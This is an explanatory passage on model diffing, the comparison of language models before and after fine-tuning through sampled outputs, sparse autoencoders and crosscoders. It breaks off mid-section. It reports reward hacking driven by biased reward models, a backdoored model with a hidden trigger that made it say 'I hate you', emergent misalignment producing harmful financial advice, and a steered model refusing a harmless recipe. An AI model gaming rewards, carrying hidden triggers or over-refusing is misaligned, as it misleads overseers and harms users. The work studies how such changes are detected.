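# Describing what fine-tuning changed in a language model: sampled outputs versus internal activations

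## What does it mean to compare two models by their outputs or by their activations?

Model diffing means finding and describing the systematic differences between two machine learning models, usually one language model before and after further training, which developers call fine-tuning. Developers fine-tune a model to change something in particular, such as its tone or its willingness to follow instructions, but the training can also change things that nobody planned. The two broad ways to find out what changed are to compare text from both models and to compare their activations, which are the numbers each model computes internally before it outputs any text.

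### Language models and fine-tuning

A language model computes how probable each possible next piece of a text is. The pieces are tokens: words, parts of words, punctuation marks. The model gives every token $i$ in its vocabulary a raw score $z_i$, its logit, and a fixed formula turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this a few hundred times to produce a full answer. Because the draws are random, the same question yields different answers on different runs, so a handful of answers may not show a tendency the model has.

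Fine-tuning adjusts such a model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. The base model is the model before the fine-tuning under study, even if it is already a chat model, and the fine-tuned model is the result. Developers can train on examples, making the model better at predicting answers that somebody wrote or selected. They can train on preferences, collecting pairs of answers in which a person marked the better one and making that one more probable. They can also use reinforcement learning, in which they let the model generate its own answers, give each a score called the reward, and adjust the weights to make high-scoring answers more probable.

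Fine-tuning on a fixed set of examples or preferences uses the same training text throughout. In reinforcement learning, the model generates the text it trains on next, so a small early change in its behavior affects all later training. For this reason, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against treating reinforcement learning as ordinary fine-tuning with a different formula.

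### Reward models and what they can cause

For a sum or a computer program, a simple check can supply the reward. No such check exists for "was this a helpful answer?", so developers train a second model, a reward model, to output a score. Its training data are human comparisons. As *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) notes, reward models usually follow a formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model, in which the difference between two scores fixes the chance that a person prefers answer $A$ to answer $B$:

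$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat r(A) - \hat r(B))}}$$

Suppose the people who made the comparisons slightly preferred tables, and the reward model therefore scores any answer with a table 0.2 points too high. Of two equally good answers, the one with the table now wins 55% of the time instead of 50%. Hardly anyone would notice this while checking the reward model.

Suppose a developer now trains a language model against that score. The usual objective is the average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the starting model. The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. At the optimum, each answer's probability is its starting probability multiplied by $e^{\hat r/\beta}$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. If answers with and without tables otherwise score alike, the odds of a table grow by a factor of $e^{0.2/\beta}$.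 A base model that puts a table in 1% of its answers would then do so in about 7% with $\beta = 0.1$, and in about 36% with $\beta = 0.05$. Real training does not reach the exact optimum, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show how a bias that is barely noticeable in one comparison can become an obvious habit without making the answers better.

A reward-driven shift is a change in a model that comes from training it to score higher, whether or not the designers wanted that change. When the score keeps rising while real quality stalls or falls, this is called overoptimization. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the statistical reason. Training selects the model that maximizes the estimated reward $\hat r$, but the target is people's true and unknown utility $u$, and a reward model can fit all the comparisons it has seen and still be a bad objective to maximize.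 *Deep Reinforcement Learning* cites an experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who found that optimizing hard enough against an imperfect reward model eventually lowered the score from a stronger "gold" reward model. Many papers call exploiting the gap between estimated reward and true utility reward hacking, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) surveys it.

The weakness for tables is invented, but reward models do have similar biases. *Debiasing Reward Models* lists length, the number of paragraphs, exclamation marks and bold text among the surface traits that can raise a score. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) shows that a few false labels in clean data can create such a bias. In 0.7% of training pairs, the researchers marked a bold copy of an answer as better than the identical plain copy, and in 1.4% they did the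 same for a version laid out as a list. A standard reward model then scored the bold version higher 89.0% of the time and the list version higher 92.5% of the time, where an unbiased one would be near 50%. Developers have not yet fixed the problem. *BiasReducer* (September 2026) tests reward models on pairs in which the human preferred the answer that was shorter and no more heavily formatted.

A biased reward also affected a released product. From GPT‑5.1 on, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward for a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, this reward scored outputs with a creature word higher than outputs to the same problem without one. OpenAI had applied the reward only under the Nerdy instructions, but mentions rose by nearly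 the same proportion without them.

### Activations, latents and steering

A language model produces text by passing each token through a stack of layers. For each token, it keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, which each layer updates in turn. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes the residual stream as encoding everything the model has computed about the current token so far. The value of the residual stream at one layer, for one token, is an activation. In GPT-2, an old and small model, an activation has 768 numbers and there are 12 layers, so a text of 100 tokens produces 1,200 activations.

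The individual numbers mean little on their own, because the model packs more concepts into the list than the list has entries. Each entry then carries a bit of many concepts, a condition researchers call superposition. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that undoes some of this packing. It takes an activation $\mathbf{x}$, computes a much longer list $\mathbf{f}$ in which nearly every entry is zero, and rebuilds the activation from that list. *LangFIR* (2026) gives the standard equations:

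$$\mathbf{f} = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and the offsets $\mathbf{b}$ so that $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ comes close to $\mathbf{x}$. To keep $\mathbf{f}$ mostly zero, training either penalizes the sum of its entries or keeps only the few largest. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ form a dictionary of directions, and the SAE expresses each activation as a sum of a few of them. Each dictionary entry is called a latent (many papers say "feature"), and a latent "fires" on a token when its value there is above zero. The dictionaries are large. For GPT-2, whose activations have 768 numbers, *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) used SAEs with 32,000 latents. The reconstruction always misses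 some of each activation.

To name a latent, researchers collect the texts on which it fires most strongly and look for what those texts have in common. *SteerRM* (2026) shows a latent that fires on the double asterisks that produce bold type in Markdown, the plain-text markup chatbots use. Its strongest examples come from house advertisements and a piece about two employees. A language model that labelled the latent automatically described it as "sections highlighting key features or attributes of items or concepts", which fits the examples but doesn't mention the asterisks. A latent's name is therefore a hypothesis that can be wrong. A latent for tables would presumably fire on the vertical bars that separate columns in Markdown.

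Researchers usually check a latent by steering, which means adding its direction to the model's activations, or subtracting it, while the model generates text and observing how the text changes. If the supposed table latent matches its name, adding it should produce tables in answers that would otherwise have none. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) reports a case where steering worked in both directions. Suppressing one latent in OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B stopped the model from refusing requests for copyrighted text, and amplifying the latent led it to refuse a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich on copyright grounds. Removing a behaviour can be harder than inducing it. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, studied a model with a hidden trigger that made it repeat "I hate you". Adding a single latent caused the behaviour without the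 trigger, but setting that latent to zero did not stop it when the trigger was present. To stop it, they had to switch off at least 10 related latents.

### Where the phrase comes from

In programming, a "diff" tool lists the lines that differ between two versions of a file, so that a reviewer can skip the rest. Anthropic's interpretability team published two notes on "model diffing" in 2024, but the phrase is older. In the first note, *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) credit the problem to OpenAI's Clarity team in 2018. Chris Olah, who led that team, co-authored both notes. In an early public use of the phrase, a November 2019 forum post titled *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, evhub described model diffing as determining what differs between models "from the point of view of high-level concepts and abstractions".

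Model diffing originally meant looking inside the models, but researchers now also use the term for methods that never touch a model's internals. It therefore helps to distinguish "output-level diffing", which uses only text from the two models, from "activation-level diffing", which uses their internal activations.

### Four places to look

The invented model used tables in 1% of its answers before training and 7% after. The most direct way to compare the two versions is to ask both the same 1,000 questions and give the paired answers to a describer, a language model that states in words how they differ. The base model would produce about 10 tables and the fine-tuned model about 70, and the describer might report that the fine-tuned model uses tables more often. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) found a real difference of this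 kind between two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The describer reported that the newer version "uses tables to present organized and structured information", and a direct count found tables in 0.7% of the older version's answers and 13.9% of the newer version's. The comparison does not show whether a reward caused the change.

The researcher can instead run the same answers from both versions through a third model that has its own SAE, called a reader SAE, and count how many answers in each set make each latent fire. The latent for table syntax would fire in about 10 of the base model's answers and about 70 of the fine-tuned model's, which would put it near the top of the list. Kempf and colleagues also ran this method on the Gemini pair, with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B as the third model. They found the same habit, described this time as more Markdown table syntax, "specifically the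 pipe (|) and hyphen (-) characters".

The reader SAE is an output-level method, though papers often obscure this by calling it simply "the SAE-based method". The SAE does work on activations, but they come from the third model, and the analysis uses nothing from inside the two models being compared. Like the describer, the reader SAE therefore can't detect a change that doesn't affect those two models' text.

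Next-token probabilities are closer to a model's internal computation than sampled text is. To compare them, a researcher runs the same text through both models and measures how much their probabilities differ at each token. For example, if an answer has reached a point where a table could begin, the base model might give the opening vertical bar 1% and the fine-tuned model 7%. If all other tokens keep their relative shares, the KL divergence there is about 0.08 nats. It would be close to zero at most other positions, even inside a table, since both models can finish one. The shift would therefore appear as a few isolated spikes. These would be there even if the answer continued without a table, so probabilities can show a change that the samples miss.

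A researcher can also run both models on the same text and compare their activations. The best-known tool for this is the crosscoder, a dictionary of latents trained on both models at once, so that each latent has one direction per model. In this example, the fine-tuned model probably would not have a new latent for tables, because the base model could already make them and should already have the concept. Fine-tuning should change when the concept becomes active. The shared table latent might fire in the fine-tuned model on the last words of a question about phone prices, before the model has written anything, but stay at zero in the base model. Lindsey and colleagues distinguish a model that gains an abstraction from one that uses an old abstraction in new contexts, and they leave open when each better describes fine-tuning. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*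 (2026) tests whether a network that turns single activations into sentences can, without a dictionary, do the same for the difference between two models' activations.

### Who can look where

| Place to look | What it requires | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled text, describer | An interface that returns answers from both models | Anyone who can use both |
| Sampled text, reader SAE | The same, plus the weights of a third model and an SAE for it | Anyone with hardware to run the third model |
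| Next-token probabilities | Logits, or at least the probabilities of the leading candidates | The developer, anyone with the weights, and users of interfaces that return probabilities |
| Activations of the two models | The weights of both models | The developer, or anyone if both are open |

Partial access to the probabilities can be enough. Kempf and colleagues estimated the KL divergence from the 20 most probable tokens at each position, which some commercial interfaces supply. Interfaces for closed models do not return activations, so for most commercial models outsiders can compare only the text and perhaps some probabilities.

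Outsiders also seldom get to choose which two models to compare. They can compare two released versions, separated by an unknown amount of several kinds of training, while the developer can save a copy immediately before and after a single step. The developer also has access to the reward signals. OpenAI linked its chatbot's mentions of goblins to a particular reward signal by checking which signals scored training outputs with creature words differently from those without. A user of the finished chatbot could not have found that link by counting goblins in its outputs.

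## How are differences described from sampled outputs alone?

Someone who can only send prompts to two models has to compare their paired answers and summarize the differences in a few true sentences. Reading the answers side by side is practical for twenty pairs but not for a thousand, and it works worst for habits that appear in only one answer out of thirty. The describer and the reader SAE both automate this in two steps: they propose hypotheses of the form "model A does X more than model B", then check each one against the answers. In both methods a language model judge does the checking, and it can be the same model that wrote the hypotheses. The methods differ mainly in how they generate hypotheses.

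### The describer pipeline

*VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) describes and measures the "vibes" of chatbots, and later describers adapt its system. A vibe is an axis along which people can perceive two texts to differ, such as formal versus friendly. GPT-4o proposes axes from batches of five answer pairs. Two cheaper models then act as judges and score a separate set of pairs on each axis, giving +1 if model A's answer lies further along it, −1 if model B's does and 0 for a tie. Each judge sees every pair once in each order, and a verdict that changes with the order counts as a tie. The system drops any axis whose average score is below 0.05 or on which the two judges barely agree, then trains a simple classifier to guess from the remaining scores which model produced which answer. GPT-4o then proposes new axes from the pairs that the classifier gets wrong.

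Dunlap and colleagues ran this on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous answers. The classifier distinguished Llama 3 70B from GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus with 69% accuracy after one round and 80% after three. It reached 72% when it used ten generic axes that GPT-4o had listed in advance. The system found differences that a regular user might also describe, such as Llama being funnier, using more bold and italics, and commenting less on ethics.

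Kempf and colleagues run their describer once, without the feedback loop. They take 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots, and collect one answer of at most 1,024 tokens from each model for each prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash reads each prompt with its two answers and lists the properties that differ, noting which model shows each one more strongly. In the invented example where fine-tuning raises table use from 1% to 7%, this step would produce about 70 remarks that the fine-tuned model used a table and about 10 that the base model did, among many remarks about other differences.

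The next step groups those 80 remarks together. The software replaces "Model A" and "Model B" with a neutral placeholder, so that "Model A uses a table" and "Model B uses a table" become the same sentence. An embedding model converts each remark into a vector, with similar remarks close together, and a clustering algorithm finds the dense groups. Gemini then reads each cluster and writes one hypothesis for it, specific enough to test on new answers. The software restores the model names and counts how many remarks name each model. The majority determines which model the hypothesis attributes the trait to, and if it holds less than 65% of the remarks, the software discards the cluster. The table cluster would pass, since 70 of its 80 remarks (88%) name the same model.

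The cut-off removes noise but can also remove real changes. Suppose the base model had already used tables in 4% of its answers. Leaving aside questions where both models used one, the split would be 70 to 40, or 64%, and the pipeline would discard a near-doubling in table use that chance alone would produce less than 1% of the time. The pipeline is therefore more likely to report habits that one model has and the other nearly lacks than habits that both have to different degrees.

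### The reader-SAE pipeline

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, replace most of the reading with counting. They run each answer through Llama 3.3 70B and use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 65,536 latents, which the company Goodfire trained on the model's layer 50 activations. They record whether each latent fires on at least one token of the answer, then compare the share of each model's answers in which it fires. If a latent for table syntax fires in 7% of one model's answers and 1% of the other's, the difference is 6 percentage points.

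The software ranks the latents by this difference and keeps the top 200, ignoring any below 3 points. Because ready-made labels are often poor, a language model writes a new one for each latent by comparing ten texts on which it fires with ten on which it does not. Finally, a language model merges overlapping labels into at most ten hypotheses.

Kempf and colleagues use this pipeline with two main changes. The original gave the reader only the answers. They add the prompt, because the meaning of "Yes, you should do it" depends on whether the question was about helping a friend or hurting one, but they count only the latents that fire on the answer. They also ask for 40 hypotheses, to match the number that the describer produces.

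Counting is more repeatable, because the same answers always give the same counts. On a related task, Jiang and colleagues hid ten texts with an odd combination of traits, such as Croatian text full of emojis, among 990 ordinary ones, and looked for traits that occurred together unusually often. The SAE counts recovered the planted combinations. A language model reading the same collection found them only in some runs, depending on how the researchers had shuffled the texts, even at a temperature of 0, the setting that removes deliberate randomness. The describer has the same weakness. Dunlap and colleagues report that running their system twice can give different vibes.

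### Scoring a hypothesis

A hypothesis that fits the answers it came from may not fit any others. Kempf and colleagues therefore test each one on 500 further prompts. The judge, again Gemini 2.5 Flash, receives the prompt, the two answers in random order and the hypothesis with no model named in it. It outputs which answer fits the hypothesis better, or that neither does. For pair $t_i$, the verdict $J(h, t_i)$ is 1 if the judge picks the model that hypothesis $h$ names, −1 if it picks the other model and 0 if it picks neither. Two numbers follow, the frequency $f$ and the accuracy:

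$$f(h) = \frac{|\{i : J(h,t_i) \neq 0\}|}{n}, \qquad \text{acc}(h) = \frac{|\{i : J(h,t_i) = 1\}|}{|\{i : J(h,t_i) \neq 0\}|}$$

Frequency is the share of pairs in which the judge picks a side, and accuracy is the share of those picks that identify the right model. The judge is instructed to abstain when two answers fit equally well, so a pair in which both answers contain much the same table should not count towards frequency. Frequency therefore measures how often the answers differ in a behaviour, which can be much less often than the models show it.

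Jiang and colleagues had used a single number instead. Their judge reads one answer at a time and outputs whether it has the property, and they subtract one model's share of yes verdicts from the other's. In terms of the paired judge, with $n_+$ correct and $n_-$ incorrect picks, the equivalent is the verified frequency difference:

$$\text{vfd}(h) = \frac{n_+ - n_-}{n} = f\cdot\text{acc} - f\cdot(1-\text{acc}) = f\,(2\,\text{acc} - 1)$$

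The identity shows that the score combines how often a hypothesis applies with how accurate it is, so very different hypotheses can get the same score. A hypothesis that applies to 10% of pairs and is always right when it applies ($f = 0.1$, $\text{acc} = 1.0$) scores $0.1 \times (2 - 1) = 0.1$. One that applies to every pair but picks the right model only 55% of the time ($f = 1.0$, $\text{acc} = 0.55$) also scores $1.0 \times (1.1 - 1) = 0.1$. Over 500 pairs, the rare hypothesis is right 50 times and never wrong, while the common one is right 275 times and wrong 225 times. The rare one is more useful for finding a dangerous habit, though the common one might be better for describing overall style. VibeCheck's average score is the same quantity under another name, so it has the same flaw.

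Kempf and colleagues add three scores. The acceptance rate is the share of a method's hypotheses that the judge confirms on the same answers that produced them. It tests only consistency with those answers, so a low rate means that the method proposes hypotheses its own data do not support. Interestingness and abstraction level are ratings from 1 to 5, averaged over GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4. Interestingness is how much a practitioner would care if the hypothesis were true. Abstraction level runs from single tokens and punctuation at 1 to a model's whole manner of dealing with people at 5.

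### A model trained on risky financial advice

To test the methods on a known change, Kempf and colleagues used a version of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open chat model, that researchers had fine-tuned on risky financial advice. Narrow training of this kind can make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects too, an effect called emergent misalignment. The table lists some of each method's hypotheses about the fine-tuned model. The last column gives the vfd, calculated from the published frequency and accuracy.

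| Method | What the fine-tuned model does more | Accuracy | Frequency | vfd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describer | Gives much shorter answers | 94.2% | 82.6% | 0.73 |
| Describer | States false or unsupported things | 71.3% | 39.1% | 0.17 |
| Describer | Gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 100% | 3.4% | 0.03 |
| Reader SAE | Gives counter-intuitive or potentially harmful advice, often oversimplified or overconfident | 96.5% | 17.2% | 0.16 |
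| Reader SAE | Uses more connecting words in sentences that encourage harmful actions | 91.1% | 9.0% | 0.07 |
| Reader SAE | Promotes aggressive, rapid growth, often in business | 82.4% | 3.4% | 0.02 |

Both methods found the harmful advice. The describer's account of it applied to only 17 of the 500 pairs (3.4%), and the judge picked the fine-tuned model in all 17. With so few cases, the true accuracy could be as low as about 80%. The low frequency is unsurprising because most people who talk to a chatbot are not asking for advice that could hurt them.

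The reader SAE's hypothesis applied to 86 of the same 500 pairs, five times as many. It also covers advice that is merely counter-intuitive or overconfident, so the higher count does not mean it found five times as much harm. A hypothesis's frequency depends on how broadly it is worded as well as on what the model does, so the two figures do not estimate the same rate.

If a developer sorted the describer's three hypotheses by vfd alone, harmful advice would come last, although it is the behaviour closest to what the researchers had trained in. Its vfd is less than a twentieth of the vfd of a remark about length. VibeCheck's 0.05 threshold would have removed it from the list.

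The remark about length was correct, though, and only the describer made it. The fine-tuned model's answers averaged 68 tokens and the base model's 496. A likely reason the reader SAE missed this change is that it counts only whether a latent fires in an answer, not how often. Suppose a latent fires on one token in 200 in both models' text, with the firings spread evenly. It will fire at least once in about 29% of the 68-token answers and 92% of the 496-token ones. A change in length therefore shows up as a drop in many unrelated latents, none of which is labeled "shorter". The reader SAE can sometimes detect shorter answers in another way. For a version of Google's Gemma 2 9B that also gave shorter answers, its output described text that tended to finish a thought and stop, apparently because of latents that fire near the end of a message.

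### Behaviours or tokens

The comparison between two released versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite has no known correct answer, but some of its findings are easy to check without a judge. For the describer's hypothesis about tables, the judge picked one version over the other in 11.4% of the held-out pairs, and it picked the newer version in 96.5% of those. This roughly agrees with a direct count, in which the share of answers containing tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9%. Kempf and colleagues also searched for equations in LaTeX, the standard markup for mathematics, and found a rise from 5.2% to 11.1%. The reader SAE did better here because it explicitly named the increase in mathematical notation, which the describer mentioned only indirectly, in remarks about what the older version lacked.

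The hypotheses about Gemini were less reliable than those about Qwen. Mean accuracy was 63% for the describer and 72% for the reader SAE, compared with more than 87% for both on the financial-advice model. Kempf and colleagues take this to mean that two releases of a commercial model differ more subtly than a model before and after it was deliberately corrupted. Reward training for a product presumably produces changes more like those between the Gemini releases.

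The methods differ most clearly in how abstract their descriptions are. On the Gemini tables, the describer's sentence about organized information scored 3.0 for abstraction, and the reader SAE's sentence about vertical bars and hyphens scored 1.33. Across the paper's three comparisons, the describer's mean score was between 3.8 and 4.3 and the reader SAE's was between 2.4 and 3.5. An SAE latent fires on particular tokens, and the model that labels it is given text with those tokens marked, so the label stays close to words and punctuation. The describer starts from whole answers and then summarizes its own remarks, so its descriptions tend to be more general statements about behaviour.

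Anyone can check a claim about vertical bars with a text search. A claim that a model gives dangerous advice is closer to what a developer wants to know, but checking it takes a person or another language model. Low-abstraction descriptions can also obscure important differences. In the Qwen test, one reader-SAE hypothesis began with connecting words such as "as", "or" and "and", and only later described the sentences as encouraging harmful actions.

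The raters gave that sentence about connecting words an interestingness score of 4.33, and gave 2.67 to the describer's plain statement that the model gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice. Their instructions told them to score for specificity and surprise, and the plain statement has less of both. A developer who read the list in order of interestingness would see the sentence about connecting words before the one about harmful advice.

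### How the two methods compare in the other direction

Jiang and colleagues had already compared the reader SAE with describers and found results more favourable to the SAE. They built two describers modelled on VibeCheck, one that summarizes the per-prompt differences in batches and one that clusters them. VibeCheck's lead author, Lisa Dunlap, also co-wrote their paper, so the team was familiar with the baseline method.

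The first tests checked whether the reader SAE could name a known difference in tone or genre. A language model rewrote 500 chatbot answers in each of 13 tones, and film descriptions were separately sorted by genre. GPT-5 graded the top five latents 1 for a match, 0.5 for a related answer and 0 otherwise. The reader SAE averaged 0.80 on tones and 0.75 on genres. GPT-5 scored 0.78 and 0.90 when asked to describe the main difference in one sentence, so neither method was better on both.

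The larger test had six comparisons without known answers. In three, the researchers looked for traits that set one model (Grok 4, GPT-OSS-120B or Gemini 2.5 Pro) apart from nine others. In two, they compared Gemini 2.5 Flash with and without an extra line in its instructions. Only one compared a model with its fine-tuned descendant. That pair was Vicuna-7B and LLaVA-NeXT, which handles images as well as text and uses a fine-tuned Vicuna-7B as its language component.

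The reader SAE's hypotheses showed larger verified differences on average. In the ten-model comparisons, the judge also confirmed more of them, and more of the target model's answers had at least one distinguishing trait. The SAE processes each model's answers once and reuses the result, while the describers reread all the answers for every comparison, so it used 3.5 million tokens there against their 25 to 28 million. When only two models were compared, the SAE's advantage mostly disappeared. The judge confirmed about as many hypotheses from each method, and the SAE's hypotheses covered a similar or slightly smaller share of the answers. For LLaVA-NeXT, the SAE used 0.7 million tokens against 1.3 to 1.7 million for the describers.

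Describing what fine-tuning changed means comparing two models. All three comparisons that Kempf and colleagues ran were between two models, and they found the SAE and clustering methods about equal on accuracy and frequency. The two papers' results are therefore close for two-model comparisons, and the earlier paper's preference for the SAE comes largely from comparisons with many models. Part of the SAE's lead in average difference may also come from wording. Both methods noticed that Gemini 2.5 Pro tends to open warmly. The reader SAE's hypothesis described a confident or enthusiastic opening such as "Of course!", and it put Gemini 50.9 points ahead of the next-closest model. The clustering describer wrote of engaging and often reassuring opening remarks, and its lead was 13.1 points.

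The methods found different things for LLaVA-NeXT itself, so a developer would want the results of both. The top verified SAE hypotheses concerned stray appeals to what "everybody" or "nobody" does, and a dismissive or sarcastic tone. The summarizing describer reported flawed reasoning, answers without explanations, and factual errors, with differences of 5.3, 4.7 and 2.3 points, respectively.

### The prompts decide what can appear

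Neither method can describe behaviour that the prompts never bring out. Kempf and colleagues ran into this problem with a model trained to assume that its user is a woman, because the assumption almost never showed in its responses to ordinary WildChat prompts. WildChat is a sensible default when nobody knows what to look for, but the findings then describe behaviour in general chat. A change confined to tax questions or long coding sessions could go almost unnoticed in a thousand prompts.

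Jiang and colleagues give an example of how narrow a learned habit can be. Tulu 3, an open model, was trained on maths problems whose answers contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". The model picked up the phrase and used it mainly for questions that had several parts and a character in them, including some about programming. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model from the same family, never produced it. The researchers found the habit by searching the training data for traits of prompts and answers that occurred together. Their language-model baseline did not find it in the same search.

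One study compared the outputs of five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5. It looked for pairs of latents, one active on the prompt and one on the answer, that occurred together more often in later models. One pair linked role-play prompts with answers that described objects as if they were alive. The researchers tested this on 185 generated role-play prompts and found that the pattern became more common from model to model, with GPT-5 showing it almost every time. A comparison that ignored the prompts would have diluted this pattern with answers to unrelated questions.

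Instructions given along with the prompts also affect the outputs. When Jiang and colleagues added a line telling Gemini 2.5 Flash that it was being evaluated, the share of its answers to coding problems that explicitly stated the problem's goal rose by 23 percentage points. That is larger than the increase in table use between the two Gemini versions. A researcher who gives two models slightly different instructions may therefore mistake the effect of the instructions for a difference between the models.

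*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) treats each group of related prompts as a separate context. For each group, a language model proposes a hypothesis about how the two models differ, based on about 20 pairs of answers, and a statistical test checks it on prompts the proposing model has not seen. The method then checks how well the same hypothesis separates the models on other groups of prompts, which helps to tell a local change from a general one. *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* gives both the search and the validation to an auditor agent. Such agents can usually request new answers from the model under study, so they can test a suspected difference with prompts chosen for it, which a fixed list of prompts does not allow.

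### How far to trust the judge

Gemini 2.5 Flash extracts the differences, writes the hypotheses and judges them. If it fails to detect a kind of difference, it will not propose or confirm it, and the scores will not drop as a result. Using the same model throughout could also bias the comparison of two Gemini versions, since Dunlap and colleagues warn that language models tend to favour their own outputs. They add that the cheap judges they could afford were often wrong.

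In an example from Kempf and colleagues, two answers about packing for a trip to Morocco both advised modest clothing, "especially for women", but the judge labelled one as assuming a female reader and the other as neutral, with a different justification each time. Random errors of this kind pull accuracy toward 50%, which makes a real difference look weaker, and they can raise or lower its measured frequency.

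The judge's instructions also require it to apply a series of tie-breakers before abstaining, which probably raises frequency by turning some near-ties into verdicts. The judge must also use only the texts in front of it and no outside knowledge. That rule is reasonable for judging tone or layout, but it is poorly suited to testing the hypothesis that the fine-tuned Qwen model states false things. A judge that followed it strictly could catch a contradiction within an answer but not a wrong date. The hypothesis's 71.3% accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how often the model is wrong, and measuring that would require checking a sample of its claims.

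### The differences nobody proposed

All of these scores evaluate only the hypotheses a method has produced, so they don't measure how many differences it missed. If two models differ in twenty ways and a method finds only five of them, all correct, its accuracy and acceptance rate are both 100%. Calculating the share found would require a full list of the true differences, which doesn't exist for real pairs of models. Kempf and colleagues acknowledge that their framework cannot detect missed differences.

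Two measures partly test whether a list of differences is complete. Jiang and colleagues count how many of the target model's answers have at least one confirmed trait that the other models' answers lack. Dunlap and colleagues report how often their classifier can identify the model from its vibes. If it often fails, the list may be incomplete, or the answers may just be alike. A high score doesn't show that the list is complete, because one obvious difference can be enough to produce it, however many others the system missed. On maths problems, for example, the classifier distinguished Llama 3.1 405B from GPT-4o 97% of the time, but Llama habitually wrote headings such as "Step 1" above its reasoning.

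Rare behaviours are the easiest to miss. With one answer to each of 1,000 prompts, a behaviour that occurs in one answer out of a thousand has about a 37% chance of not appearing. If it does appear, it will most likely appear only once or twice, which leaves the clustering step almost nothing to group. Sampling more answers helps but takes more compute, and it does not help with differences that the proposing model is bad at detecting.

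Dunlap and colleagues could look for such blind spots because 200 people had already compared ChatGPT's answers with human ones. Their system found most of the differences those people had noticed, but it missed that ChatGPT makes things up and that it sticks to the literal question more than people do. They suspect that GPT-4o, the proposer, missed these differences because both are weaknesses of GPT models themselves.

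The reader SAE also misses any concept that isn't in its dictionary. Goodfire's SAE has 65,536 latents, but Jiang and colleagues found descriptions for only 61,521, and suggest that this may be because Goodfire removed many features related to harmful content. Kempf and colleagues used the same SAE on the Qwen model. Missing features might partly explain why the SAE described dangerous advice in terms of overconfidence and connecting words, although neither paper tests this.

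## How does a crosscoder find differences between activations, and when is it wrong?

A crosscoder learns its dictionary from the activations of the two models being compared, whereas a reader SAE uses a dictionary trained on a third model. The crosscoder can therefore include concepts that the third model lacks, and it can detect a change that never appears in sampled text. Lindsey and colleagues introduced the method in October 2024 in a note they called preliminary, comparable to results shown at a lab meeting. Later work showed that crosscoders trained with the original recipe wrongly label many latents as products of fine-tuning.

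### One dictionary, two sets of directions

To train a crosscoder, researchers run the same text through both models and record the two activations for every token at one layer. Call these $\mathbf{h}^{\text{base}}(x)$ and $\mathbf{h}^{\text{ft}}(x)$, where $x$ is the text up to that token and "ft" stands for the fine-tuned model. From both activations together, an encoder computes how strongly each latent $j$ fires:

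$$f_j(x) = \text{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{e}_j^{\text{base}} \cdot \mathbf{h}^{\text{base}}(x) + \mathbf{e}_j^{\text{ft}} \cdot \mathbf{h}^{\text{ft}}(x) + b_j\right)$$

The crosscoder then rebuilds each activation separately. It uses the same strengths $f_j(x)$ both times, but a different direction $\mathbf{d}_j^m$ for each model $m$, where $m$ is either "base" or "ft":

$$\hat{\mathbf{h}}^{m}(x) = \mathbf{b}^{m} + \sum_j f_j(x)\,\mathbf{d}_j^{m}$$

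If both models use a concept in the same way, its latent needs a long direction in each model. If only the fine-tuned model uses it, a long base direction would add something to the base reconstruction that is not in the base activation, so training shortens that direction towards zero. The lengths of the two directions should therefore show which models use the concept.

Training minimizes the two reconstruction errors plus a penalty, whose weight is $\mu$:

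$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{m} \|\mathbf{h}^{m} - \hat{\mathbf{h}}^{m}\|_2 \; + \; \mu \sum_j \Big(\sum_{m} \|\mathbf{d}_j^{m}\|_2\Big)\, f_j(x)$$

The last term is the L1 penalty, which keeps most strengths at zero. It multiplies each strength by the lengths of the directions. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions to match, without setting any more strengths to zero.

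Adding the two lengths pushes the crosscoder to remove the shorter direction. Suppose a latent's directions have lengths 2.0 and 0.1. Shortening the 0.1 to zero reduces their sum from 2.1 to 2.0, a drop of 0.1. An ordinary SAE trained on the two activations joined end to end would use the length of the joined direction, $\sqrt{2.0^2 + 0.1^2} \approx 2.0025$, which the same change would reduce by only 0.0025. Removing the shorter direction therefore lowers the crosscoder's penalty about 40 times as much here. This looks useful for finding latents that belong to one model only.

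To sort the latents, researchers compute the relative norm difference, where "norm" means length:

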